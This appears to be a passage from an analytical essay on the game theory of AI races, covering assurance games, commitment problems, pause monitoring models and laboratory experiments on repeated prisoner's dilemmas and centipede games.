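In this equilibrium, each government announces itself as a "hawk" or a "dove" before deciding whether to arm. Peaceful governments say dove. Hostile ones also say dove, because this makes the other side less likely to arm. Governments in between care most about matching what the rival does, so they say hawk, accepting a higher risk of an arms race in return for knowing what to expect. If both governments say hawk, they can trust each other, since a hostile government would have said dove, and neither arms. If one says hawk and the other says dove, both arm. If both say dove,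 they remain at peace unless one of them is hostile.

If hostile governments are rare enough, almost every meeting is between two sincere doves, and the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to nearly zero. But the few hostile governments still arm against partners who trusted them. Baliga and Sjöström show that no exchange of unenforceable messages can remove this risk without making an arms race certain again. They suggest that Hitler pretended to be a dove in this way in the 1935 naval accord with Britain.

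Inspection can reassure companies more directly. It helps most if the results are public, because each company then learns both what the others are doing and what they know. If an inspector privately told one company that everyone was complying, that company would still have to worry that the others had heard nothing and were about to leave the agreement.

None of this can secure cooperation in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, where only a change in the payoffs helps. Penalties work in both games. In the agreement at the start of this section, a penalty of 2 for breaking it would leave a defector with 1 if the others complied and 0 if they didn't. Keeping the agreement would then be at least as good whatever the others did, so the company would no longer need to trust anyone. Parties who can't tell which game they are in would therefore do better with penalties than with reassurance,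 but somebody has to be able to impose the penalties.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) makes a strong case that AGI development is a prisoner's dilemma. Overfishing and climate change also look like prisoner's dilemmas at first, but they become assurance games as the damage mounts. Overfishing pays less and less as the fish disappear. AGI has no such correction, because its value does not run out with use, the first developer may lock in its lead before there is a second round, and rivals cannot easily see one another's safety failures. The prize could include an end to strategic competition and most of the wealth from automation. The argument holds even if this prize is not real, as long as the people deciding whether to build AGI believe in it.

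Hunter Ash, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, adds that countries can own nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. A country that held back could not retaliate after a rival had won. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent.

The opposing case also assumes that the prize is enormous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that a rival that saw this coming might attack before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its developer's survival if the developer lost control of it. Even under control, it would give a few people enough power to overthrow their own democracy. They infer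 that states would prefer joint restraint to winning a race, which makes the race a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game.

They also argue that verification could be far from perfect, because the more strongly states prefer joint restraint to a race, the less trust they need. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state would then hold back if it saw even an 11 percent chance that its rival would do the same.

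But in another example from the same paper, restraint requires much more confidence in the other side. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it refrains, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers just as ruinous, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent sure that China would too. The two figures differ so much because holding back while the other side goes ahead is only slightly worse than a race in the first example, but ruinous in the second.

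Katzke and Futerman suggest that states might establish enough trust just by showing each other that they are rational. Baliga and Sjöström's result counts against this, since the governments in their model are all rational and arm anyway. The danger to democracy may also deter a country's citizens more than it deters a leader who expects to hold the power. Similarly, an essay in TIME notes that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but much more to researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune.

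Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a formula that covers both views. Let A be the value of reaching AGI first, B the value of coming second, and x the chance that a cautious country wins against one that accelerates. Accelerating against a cautious rival then brings an expected gain of

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If either country accelerates, both suffer an expected loss c from accidents, misuse or war. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if g is greater than c, and an assurance game if c is greater than g.

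The payoffs also imply that the assurance game needs a trust level of at least g/c. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, so that g is 20. If c is 15, no amount of trust makes restraint worthwhile. If c is 21, a country needs to be about 95 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If c is 100, it needs to be only 20 percent sure. The boundary between the two games therefore matters less than the size of c relative to g, because an agreement just inside the assurance game is still extremely fragile. The model assumes that both countries agree on all these values and that the shared cost is the same whether one accelerates or both do.

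*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* analyzes the race in terms of two beliefs, the probability q of losing control and how bad that would be compared with how good winning would be. If neither side builds, each gets 0. A winner that keeps control gains W at the loser's expense, and if control is lost, each side loses D. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − q)W − qD. This falls below 0 when q exceeds W/(W + D), and the race is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure of 50 percent is right only if D equals W.

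The post concludes that an agreement is feasible in principle above this point, and that the hard part is assurance. Its payoffs show how hard. With disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, the trust needed is:

| Chance of losing control | Trust needed in the rival |
|---|---|
| 5% | No amount is enough |
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |

According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. On these assumptions, someone who puts it at exactly 10 percent is at the boundary where any doubt about the rival's compliance would end an agreement.

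The post correctly points out that a greater fear of losing the race never turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise the trust required. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the trust required at a 20 percent chance of disaster rises from 44 percent to 62 percent. The value of winning is also open to dispute. A commenter observes that building superintelligence quickly could allow an individual leader to live almost forever instead of dying of old age. Anyone who values winning that highly will find restraint attractive only if the chance of disaster is much greater.

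Reassurance also fails if only one side is worried enough to hold back. With the values in the table, a developer at 30 percent would be right to expect a rival at 5 percent to build, so inspectors could not reassure it. An agreement would be possible only if the rival became more worried about the technology or faced a penalty for building it.

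## Models of AI races in which agreements weaken with time

Two parties can understand each other's motives perfectly and still fail to agree if one is about to become much stronger. The rising party will want better terms once it is stronger, and it cannot bind itself now to accept the old ones. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and developed the idea to explain wars. It applies equally to promises about what a company or country will do once it has very capable AI.

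### Promises that fall due after a shift in power

War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement is nearly always better for both than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength.

Suppose two countries share a yearly flow of benefits, and a war would destroy a fifth of it for good. Each now has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 percent of the original benefits from fighting (0.5 × 0.8). Next year, one country's chance of winning will rise to 90 percent. From then on it can expect 72 percent from fighting and will not settle for less, which leaves at most 28 percent for the other. If the declining country cares enough about later years, it does better to fight now for 40 percent, even if it could have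 everything in the first year as compensation. It fights even though both countries would have preferred an even split forever.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general rule. Bargains fail when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. If war destroys a share d of the benefits and one side's chance of winning rises by Δ, two sufficiently patient countries are sure to fight when

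Δ(1 − d) > d.

With d at 0.2, this means a jump of more than 25 percentage points. In the example, a rise of 40 points in one year therefore causes a war, but the same rise might not if it were spread over five years at 8 points a year.

Fearon stresses that the declining country fights to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept later. It can have this reason to fight without fearing an attack or doubting its rival's motives, so the reassurance that can make cooperation possible in an assurance game doesn't help here.

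Promises about what happens after very capable AI is developed have the same structure. Two companies might agree that whichever first builds AGI will share the profits, so that neither needs to rush. Once one of them succeeds, it needs nothing more from the other, and its AI systems may be very good at hiding money or winning lawsuits. The other company can foresee this when it decides whether to slow down, and can instead secure a share of the profits by racing while it still has a chance. Between states, the same problem could lead to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and concludes that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

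A rising state can sometimes escape this problem, and perhaps avoid an attack, by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too, as an example. An AI leader could give a rival computing capacity before the shift in power, or accept limits built into its own chips. A promise to do so afterwards would have the same weakness as the promise it was meant to support. Powell's rule also suggests that slower AI progress would have a benefit apart from technical safety. Each shift in power would be smaller, so more bargains would survive.

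Fearon describes a second commitment problem that is closer to cheating during a pause. Two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to an open gunfight. Expecting to be neighbours for years doesn't help them, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. Fearon doubts that states often face a case this pure. In 1914 European leaders believed that striking first brought great advantages, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. In an AI pause, a great deal depends on whether the side being cheated would have time to respond.

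### Why a pause leaves less and less time to react

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how the response window changes during a pause between two countries. This window is the time a country has to answer a secret advance before the advance becomes decisive. In the main example, it equals the time the follower would need to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress. When the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

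If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that secretly restarts after 24 months has four times the research capacity it had when the pause began. It catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12, although anyone comparing the two countries' models during the pause would have seen no change.

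The payoffs are a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets 3.2 if it advances and its rival never responds, 2.5 if both hold back, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the rival advances. If inspectors catch a cheat within the response window, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. With a chance q of getting caught in time, cheating is therefore worth

1.0q + 3.2(1 − q).

This is no better than 2.5 if q is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent.

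Inspectors make findings at random, at an average rate of m per month, so their chance of catching a cheat within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A 32 percent chance requires m × w to be about 0.383, so halving the window doubles the required rate of findings. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than 1.5, its gain from joint restraint compared with a race. They will therefore pay for a 32 percent chance only if the window is at least 27 × 0.383/1.5, or 6.89 months.

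| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | What remains of the 1.5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay them.

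Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8. By then the planned 36-month pause is so close to its end that a country that cheated could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart, and the game no longer applies. Doubling the cost prevents any agreement from beginning. Slow reactions also end cooperation sooner, at month 14.8 if a country needs one month to restart its programme after a finding and at month 10.9 if it needs two.

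The countries can also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the remaining risk of catastrophe by 32 percent. Applying that cut to the risk in the payoffs raises the value of joint restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting, and the countries will pay more for monitoring. As a result, a window of 5.44 months is enough, and cooperation remains possible until month 25.5.

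Closer rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the start of the pause. The two therefore cannot make an agreement at the original monitoring cost, but they can at half that cost.

Deterring cheating takes much less monitoring than preventing it from succeeding. If there is just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable, a country that cheats anyway still has a 68 percent chance of success. Reducing that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A government that considers successful cheating by its rival intolerable may therefore reject a pause that, in the model, would deter the rival from cheating.

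### What the dates depend on

The date of 18.9 months is illustrative, because nobody knows the payoffs or the cost of monitoring. Gan assumes, following a published scenario, that development without pacing has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. But the payoffs used to calculate the date assume lower risks of 10 percent if both countries hold back, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do.

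With the scenario's own risks, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At first a race would be so dangerous that a leader who caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, and the follower knows this. The threat to restart becomes credible only once safety research during the pause has made a race survivable. If the chance of catastrophe without pacing is 25 percent instead of 75, the threat is credible from the beginning. But the countries have less to gain from restraint, and at the original monitoring cost the agreement is workable only until month 0.1. A greater danger can therefore make a pause harder to enforce even though it makes the pause more valuable.

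In Gan's model, the agreement weakens over time because compute grows. If the follower's research capacity stopped growing during the pause, its catch-up time would stay constant and monitoring would never become more expensive. Gan treats this growth as given, but a treaty could limit it, and a country that expects the pause to fail might speed it up.

The result also depends on what counts as winning. In the main example, the follower's breakout succeeds once it passes the frozen leader. But in the same simulation, a leader that waits for the scheduled restart still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. The example therefore fits a rivalry in which even a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because a country could use it for an attack. Gan also holds the leader's temptation to break out constant by assuming the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that window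 also shrinks as compute grows, the last workable date can move from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

The benefit of a pause depends on what follows it, even if everyone respects the pause. A 24-month pause reduces the global chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme. If the second country continues its programme anyway, the same pause reduces the chance only from 99 percent to 79 percent.

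Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout. Even at month 6, when monitoring is in place and affordable, each country should race if it expects the other to. As in an assurance game, doubts about the other side's compliance can therefore end cooperation, long before the passage of time would end the agreement.

Gan analyses each review of the pause separately and does not model what the countries would do if they both foresaw its end. The agreement would not unravel in the same way as the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, because its main threat is an immediate race, which doesn't rely on anyone cooperating later. Foresight could still destroy the agreement by lowering the value of joint restraint. The payoff of 2.5 for joint restraint assumes that the pause delivers its benefits. If both countries expect the pause to collapse in month 19, holding back in month 10 is worth less to them.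 Cheating then becomes relatively more attractive, and the countries will also give up less to prevent it. With the other payoffs unchanged, Gan's formula implies that if the value of joint restraint fell by about a tenth, to below roughly 2.26, the countries would need a window of more than 12 months and could not begin the agreement.

### When safety research keeps up

Time can also help an agreement hold. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can pace themselves indefinitely. Each chooses how fast to develop, up to a top speed of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, which is a fraction of that top speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Firms that pace themselves keep level with safety knowledge, so they continue to improve their AI models.

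Firms gain from racing because profit grows at rate α with a firm's own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. If the hazard of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the possible outcomes depend on the size of that hazard. When it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing in the model's basic equilibria, where they respond only to the current state of the race. When it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. Between these two cutoffs, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects.

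Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and the hazard is 0.7. If safety advances at half the top speed of development, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, so the firms could end up either pacing or racing. At 80 percent of the top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. At 20 percent, they rise to 0.8 and 1.6, and pacing is no longer an equilibrium. An agreement between these firms would therefore become stronger if safety research sped up and could collapse if it stalled, even if nobody's character changed and the hazard stayed the same.

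In the middle range, the firms can sustain pacing by credibly threatening to race forever if any of them departs from it. But in the early months of Gan's high-risk case, retaliation was too dangerous for the threat to be believable.

Agreements in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* do not weaken with time because the top speed never rises, so a firm that has paced for three years can go no faster when it cheats than it could at the start. In Gan's model, a firm that cheats later can go faster. If the top speed were 30 percent higher and safety progress stayed at 0.5, the lower cutoff in the example would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, which is above the hazard of 0.7, and pacing would fail. Whether an agreement lasts may therefore depend on whether safety research grows as quickly as the ability to race.

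### When fear outweighs the prize

A country might also hold back without expensive monitoring if it is afraid enough of losing control of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much fear this takes. In its model, two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C.

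A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ [W/0.15] × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1,

where L is its chance of losing when both do the same thing, and σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. Greater uncertainty makes a burst of speed less likely to decide the race. For two equally capable states, the model gives these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
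|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game and need to trust each other to pause. Above 8.9 times, each would pause whatever the other did, so doubts about compliance would no longer matter.

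Unequal states can fail to pause together for a different reason. If the leader would win 90 percent of the time when both states do the same thing, it pauses once C reaches about 1, whatever the laggard does. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7, because cutting corners is its best chance of overtaking. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Reassuring the laggard about the leader's good faith would not help, because the laggard hopes to exploit the leader's restraint.

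The game has only one round, but the table suggests how an agreement could weaken over time. Two states that put C at 1.2 would keep a mutual pause while σ is 0.2. If researchers then learned more about how to build superintelligence and σ fell to 0.1, both states would want to race, although neither was less afraid. Roussel and colleagues similarly expect that in a game with many rounds, a state would pause only until further safety work benefited it less than getting ahead of its rival.

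They think fear of losing control is growing, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes governments have founded since 2023. These are signs of concern, but C in the model is relative to the value of winning, so it may not have risen if governments have also come to value AI more highly over the same period.

The case for a moratorium also depends on how the model defines a pause. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, it has no risk of losing control. If a pause only postponed the same 15 percent risk, states would have much less reason to accept one, however much they feared losing control.

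### Hidden progress and sanctions

Secrecy weakens an agreement even when nothing else changes. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms see a rival's model only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that starts racing gains a lead before anyone can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the other firm races too. When the risk is in the middle range, and never too high for racing to be a credible response, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. At lower risk it fails at any lag, and at higher risk it can survive any lag. Letting outside evaluators report on internal models would shorten the lag, but this would not help firms that consider the risk low.

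Detecting a breach deters cheating only if the breach has consequences. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues study pledges that carry sanctions. The developers in their model tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most, rather than reasoning backwards from the end of the race. The simulation tracks which strategies spread.

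In the main example, an unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. If the chance that its shortcuts end in disaster is below about 33 percent, taking the risk is better for both the developer and the group. Above about 78 percent, developers choose safety without any agreement. Between these figures, the group would be better off with safe development, but unsafe development spreads.

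Han and colleagues then let developers sign a safety pledge that takes effect only if both sides sign. A developer that signs and then cuts corners has its speed reduced from 1.5 to 0.5, while one that never signed faces no sanction. Unsafe development becomes less common in the middle range, and developers remain free to take risks when the danger is low. The agreements work well if punishing a cheat slows the punisher by only 0.3, but developers that sign and then cheat can survive if it slows the punisher by 1, as much as it slows the cheat. The results are similar when an outside institution imposes the sanction, though the pledge is then voluntary only until a developer signs it.

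These agreements have two advantages that a pause in frontier AI might lack. The race in the model lasts about 100 rounds, so a sanction that slows a developer that cheats has time to work. The same sanction would do little against a developer whose first breach gave it a decisive lead. A disaster in the model also harms only the developer that took the risk, so the others can safely leave non-signers alone. If one developer's disaster would ruin everyone, letting developers refuse to sign would leave the signatories exposed to the most reckless developer in the race.

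## Laboratory experiments on cooperation that is due to end

In laboratory experiments, two people who play a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times usually cooperate at first, although backward induction implies that they will defect from the first round. Experienced players often cooperate until shortly before the end, then try to defect just before their partner does. As they play more of these repeated games, they tend to defect earlier, but in some versions of the game this change is so slow that they continue to cooperate in the first round.

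### Learning to defect first

Selten, the economist behind the chain-store paradox, and Stoecker tested this in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986). They had 35 first-year economics and business students play 25 games of ten rounds each. The students sat in separate rooms and gave their decisions over an intercom. They believed they had a new opponent in every game, but each played the same five people repeatedly. In each round, each player got 60 pfennigs if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 145 and the other lost 50.

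The students first had to learn to cooperate. In the first five games, only about 18 percent followed a pattern in which the pair cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then, once either student defected, both defected until the end. In the last five games, 96 percent did. The students also learned to defect earlier, as the average round in which they intended to defect fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th.

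The payoffs show why. Suppose a pair has cooperated for seven rounds, and one student expects the other to defect in round nine. Defecting in round eight earns the first student 165 pfennigs over the last three rounds, while waiting until round nine earns 80. But if the other student would have waited until round ten, defecting in round eight earns 50 pfennigs less than defecting in round nine. So if the other student won't defect in round eight, defecting then earns more on average than waiting until round nine when the chance that the other will defect in round nine is above 37 percent.

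In Selten and Stoecker's model of learning, a student whose opponent defected first may plan to defect one round earlier in the next game, and a student who defected first may plan to wait one round longer. These adjustments could offset each other before cooperation disappears, and Selten and Stoecker did not claim to know whether it would disappear in a longer series of games. By the last game, the average round in which students intended to defect was 5.5 in one group and 9.0 in another.

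The centipede game isolates the decision to defect first. Two players alternate turns, and on each turn a player either takes the larger share of a growing pile of money, which ends the game, or passes. For example, the first player can take 40 cents and leave 10 for the other. Each pass doubles both amounts and swaps the roles, so the second player can take 80 cents and leave 20. At the fourth and last turn, the second player can take $3.20, or pass and get $1.60 while the first player gets $6.40. A selfish player takes the $3.20. Foreseeing this, a selfish first player takes at the third turn. By the same reasoning at each earlier turn, called backward induction, the game should end at once with 40 cents and 10 cents, although both players would get more if it ended after two passes.

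*An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) found that people seldom play this way. The first player took the money immediately in 7 percent of games with four turns and 1 percent of games with six, according to the economics teaching site EconPort. Caltech's magazine reported that only one of the 138 subjects, undergraduates at Caltech and Pasadena City College, took the money at every opportunity. The chance of taking it rose with every turn, but nine subjects passed even on the fourth.

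McKelvey and Palfrey's explanation resembles the one Kreps and colleagues gave for the prisoner's dilemma. If a few players are altruists who pass anyway, a selfish player can profit by passing for a while too. Even so, players tend to take earlier as they gain experience. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) found that play unravelled somewhat faster in a replication than in the original experiment.

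### A fixed ending against a random one

Players might cooperate more in long games just because the games are long, rather than because they don't know when the games will end. Dal Bó separated the two explanations by comparing games with a fixed number of rounds to games that ended at random but had the same average length. For example, a game with a three-quarters chance of continuing after each round lasts four rounds on average, so Dal Bó compared it with a game of exactly four rounds.

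Subjects cooperated 9 percent of the time in single-round games and 38 percent of the time when each round had a three-quarters chance of being followed by another. They also cooperated more in the first round of games that ended at random than in the first round of fixed-length games of the same expected length, so the possibility of future rounds affected cooperation apart from the length of the game. In the last round of the fixed-length games, they cooperated about as rarely as subjects in single-round games.

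Dal Bó also tested how closely people follow the theory's threshold for cooperation, (T − R)/(T − P). In one version of the game, T, R and P were 100, 75 and 45 points, which gives a threshold of 0.45. In the other they were 100, 65 and 35, which gives 0.54. With a one-half chance of continuing, cooperation can be an equilibrium only in the first version. Both players cooperated in almost 19 percent of cases in the first version and less than 3 percent in the second. The theory correctly predicted this difference, but at least one player usually defected even in the first version, where retaliation could have sustained cooperation.

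### How fast cooperation unravels

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether experience makes people defect sooner. Selten and Stoecker's students defected sooner as they gained experience, but in an experiment with ten-round games that James Andreoni and John Miller published in 1993, the average first defection moved later, from round 1.5 in the first game to round 5.5 in the last. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, explain how both results can be right. They pooled the raw data from five earlier experiments, including Andreoni and Miller's, which together had 340 subjects and used games of two to ten rounds. They then ran a new experiment with 212 students at New York University, with further details in their *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*.

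Beginners in these games often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they adopt what Embrey and colleagues call a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate until a certain round as long as the other player does, and then defect until the end. In the pooled data, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 52 percent in people's first game to 79 percent in their last. As the haphazard early defections disappear, the average first defection comes later, but players who have already settled on a threshold gradually move it to an earlier round.

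The new experiment shows both changes. Students played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with a new partner for each game. Each player earned 51 points a round if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 63 and the cooperator 22 in the "easy" version, compared with 87 and 5 in the "difficult" version.

| Version | Trust needed | Cooperation in round one, games 1–15 | Cooperation in round one, games 16–30 | Average round of first defection, games 16–30 |
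|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 1.3 |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 3.1 |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 1.7 |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 5.3 |

In the easy eight-round game, first-round cooperation was still near 90 percent at the end of the experiment. But excluding pairs whose cooperation failed in round one, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved one round earlier with every ten games played. In the second half of the experiment, people in all four versions cooperated in the last round only 3 or 4 percent of the time.

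The "trust needed" in the table comes from a simplified version of the calculation for the assurance game. Suppose each player either defects throughout or cooperates until the other defects. In the easy eight-round game, cooperating with a cooperator earns 408 points, 72 more than defecting would. Cooperating with a defector earns 17 points less than defecting would, and the whole loss comes in the first round. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the other player cooperates is at least 17/(17 + 72), or 19 percent. In the difficult version, the gain falls to 48 points and the loss doubles to 34, so the chance must be at least 41 percent.

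A longer game increases the gain from cooperation without increasing the loss from trusting the wrong person. Embrey and colleagues chose their payoffs so that the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game required the same trust. If people cooperated in long games because they couldn't reason back through so many rounds, they should have cooperated more in the eight-round game, but first-round cooperation was about the same in both. The pooled data are weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because they come from only five experiments and the most cautious statistical test does not rule out chance.

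Embrey and colleagues estimated how each student learned, then simulated up to 1,000 games to see how cooperation might change with more experience. First-round cooperation soon fell below 10 percent in three of the versions, but in the easy eight-round game it could stay above 80 percent even with long experience. When they put the simulated players from that game into the difficult eight-round game, cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 games. The players learned in the same way in both games, so the payoffs alone caused the drop. Removing the most cooperative players had only a limited effect.

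### An experimental AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants recruited online played rival companies developing a technology, and 340 people completed the experiment in anonymous pairs. In every round, safe development moved a company forward one step and unsafe development one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and the two companies shared the prize if they were level.

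A winner could also lose everything. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 units each. If both are always unsafe, they can expect less than that once the maximum risk passes about 13 percent. They can expect about 27 units each at 60 percent and about 7 at 90 percent.

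Participants nevertheless chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups, compared with 64 percent in the 10 percent group. The researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general taste for risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. One reason to play unsafe is that a player who does it just once against a rival who always plays safe finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race, playing unsafe once carries a risk of only 10 percent, even in the 90 percent group.

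The clearest pattern was that participants imitated their rivals. The odds that a participant would choose the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, after controlling for the participant's own last choice and position in the race. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effect was weaker and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

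The title's claim about falling behind has less support. After a round in which both participants had been safe, those who were further behind were more likely to choose unsafe, but this was significant only when the analysis included first-round choices. After a participant's own unsafe choice, the estimates suggest a slight tendency for those further ahead to choose unsafe again. All these findings came from exploratory analyses, and the researchers caution against interpreting them as cause and effect.

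It is hard to tell whether participants were reacting to being behind or to the defection they expected next, because a rival's unsafe choice can put a safe player half a step behind and also suggest that the rival may choose unsafe again. A survey afterwards asked participants which choice they had expected from their rival, but the researchers do not report the answers. The first round is the only one in which nobody could have been responding to a rival's earlier choice or a lost lead. Many participants chose unsafe development in that round, perhaps because they expected their rival to do the same, but it also paid more whatever the rival did.

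Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma give better evidence that people act on expected defection. Selten and Stoecker asked students for their expectations and reasons in every round. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel found that people's predictions of the other player's choices were generally accurate, and that they expected play to develop differently in games with fixed and random endings. So people can foresee that cooperation will break down, even if they don't reason all the way back to the first round.

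### From student volunteers to AI companies

The students in these experiments learned to defect early by playing dozens of games, starting again with a new partner after each breakdown. Frontier developers may get only one attempt at a pause, and a company that lost a decisive race could not start again. Beginners rarely follow backward induction, but they don't cooperate reliably either. In the first easy eight-round game, 57 percent of students cooperated in round one, so both players would have cooperated in only about a third of randomly matched pairs.

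Companies also make decisions in groups. In an experiment by John Kagel and Peter McGee that Embrey and colleagues summarise, teams of two defected earlier than individuals, and their cooperation unravelled faster. The teams' discussions show that they tried to defect one round before their opponents but did not consider that their opponents might be planning the same thing. Pairs of students differ greatly from boards of directors, but this result gives no reason to expect that deliberation would make a company more patient.

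Knowing the other side's past behavior may help. When Caleb Cox and colleagues showed some players how their partner had behaved in an earlier experiment, cooperation increased. This result fits poorly with the theory of Kreps and colleagues, in which uncertainty about the partner sustains cooperation. AI executives know a great deal about one another's records and can talk before they decide, whereas most subjects in these experiments had no such knowledge and could not talk. But if a company's record is bad, knowing about it would make an agreement harder.

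Some people keep cooperating even after playing many games. In a study by Andrew Mao and colleagues, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. At first, players began defecting earlier in the games, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40 percent of the players never defected first, even when this cost them a significant amount of money. The study doesn't show whether a chief executive would accept an equivalent loss on behalf of shareholders. The students in Embrey and colleagues' experiment earned at most $34.70, and raising the stakes in the centipede game increased the share of first players who took the money at once from 7 to 15 percent.

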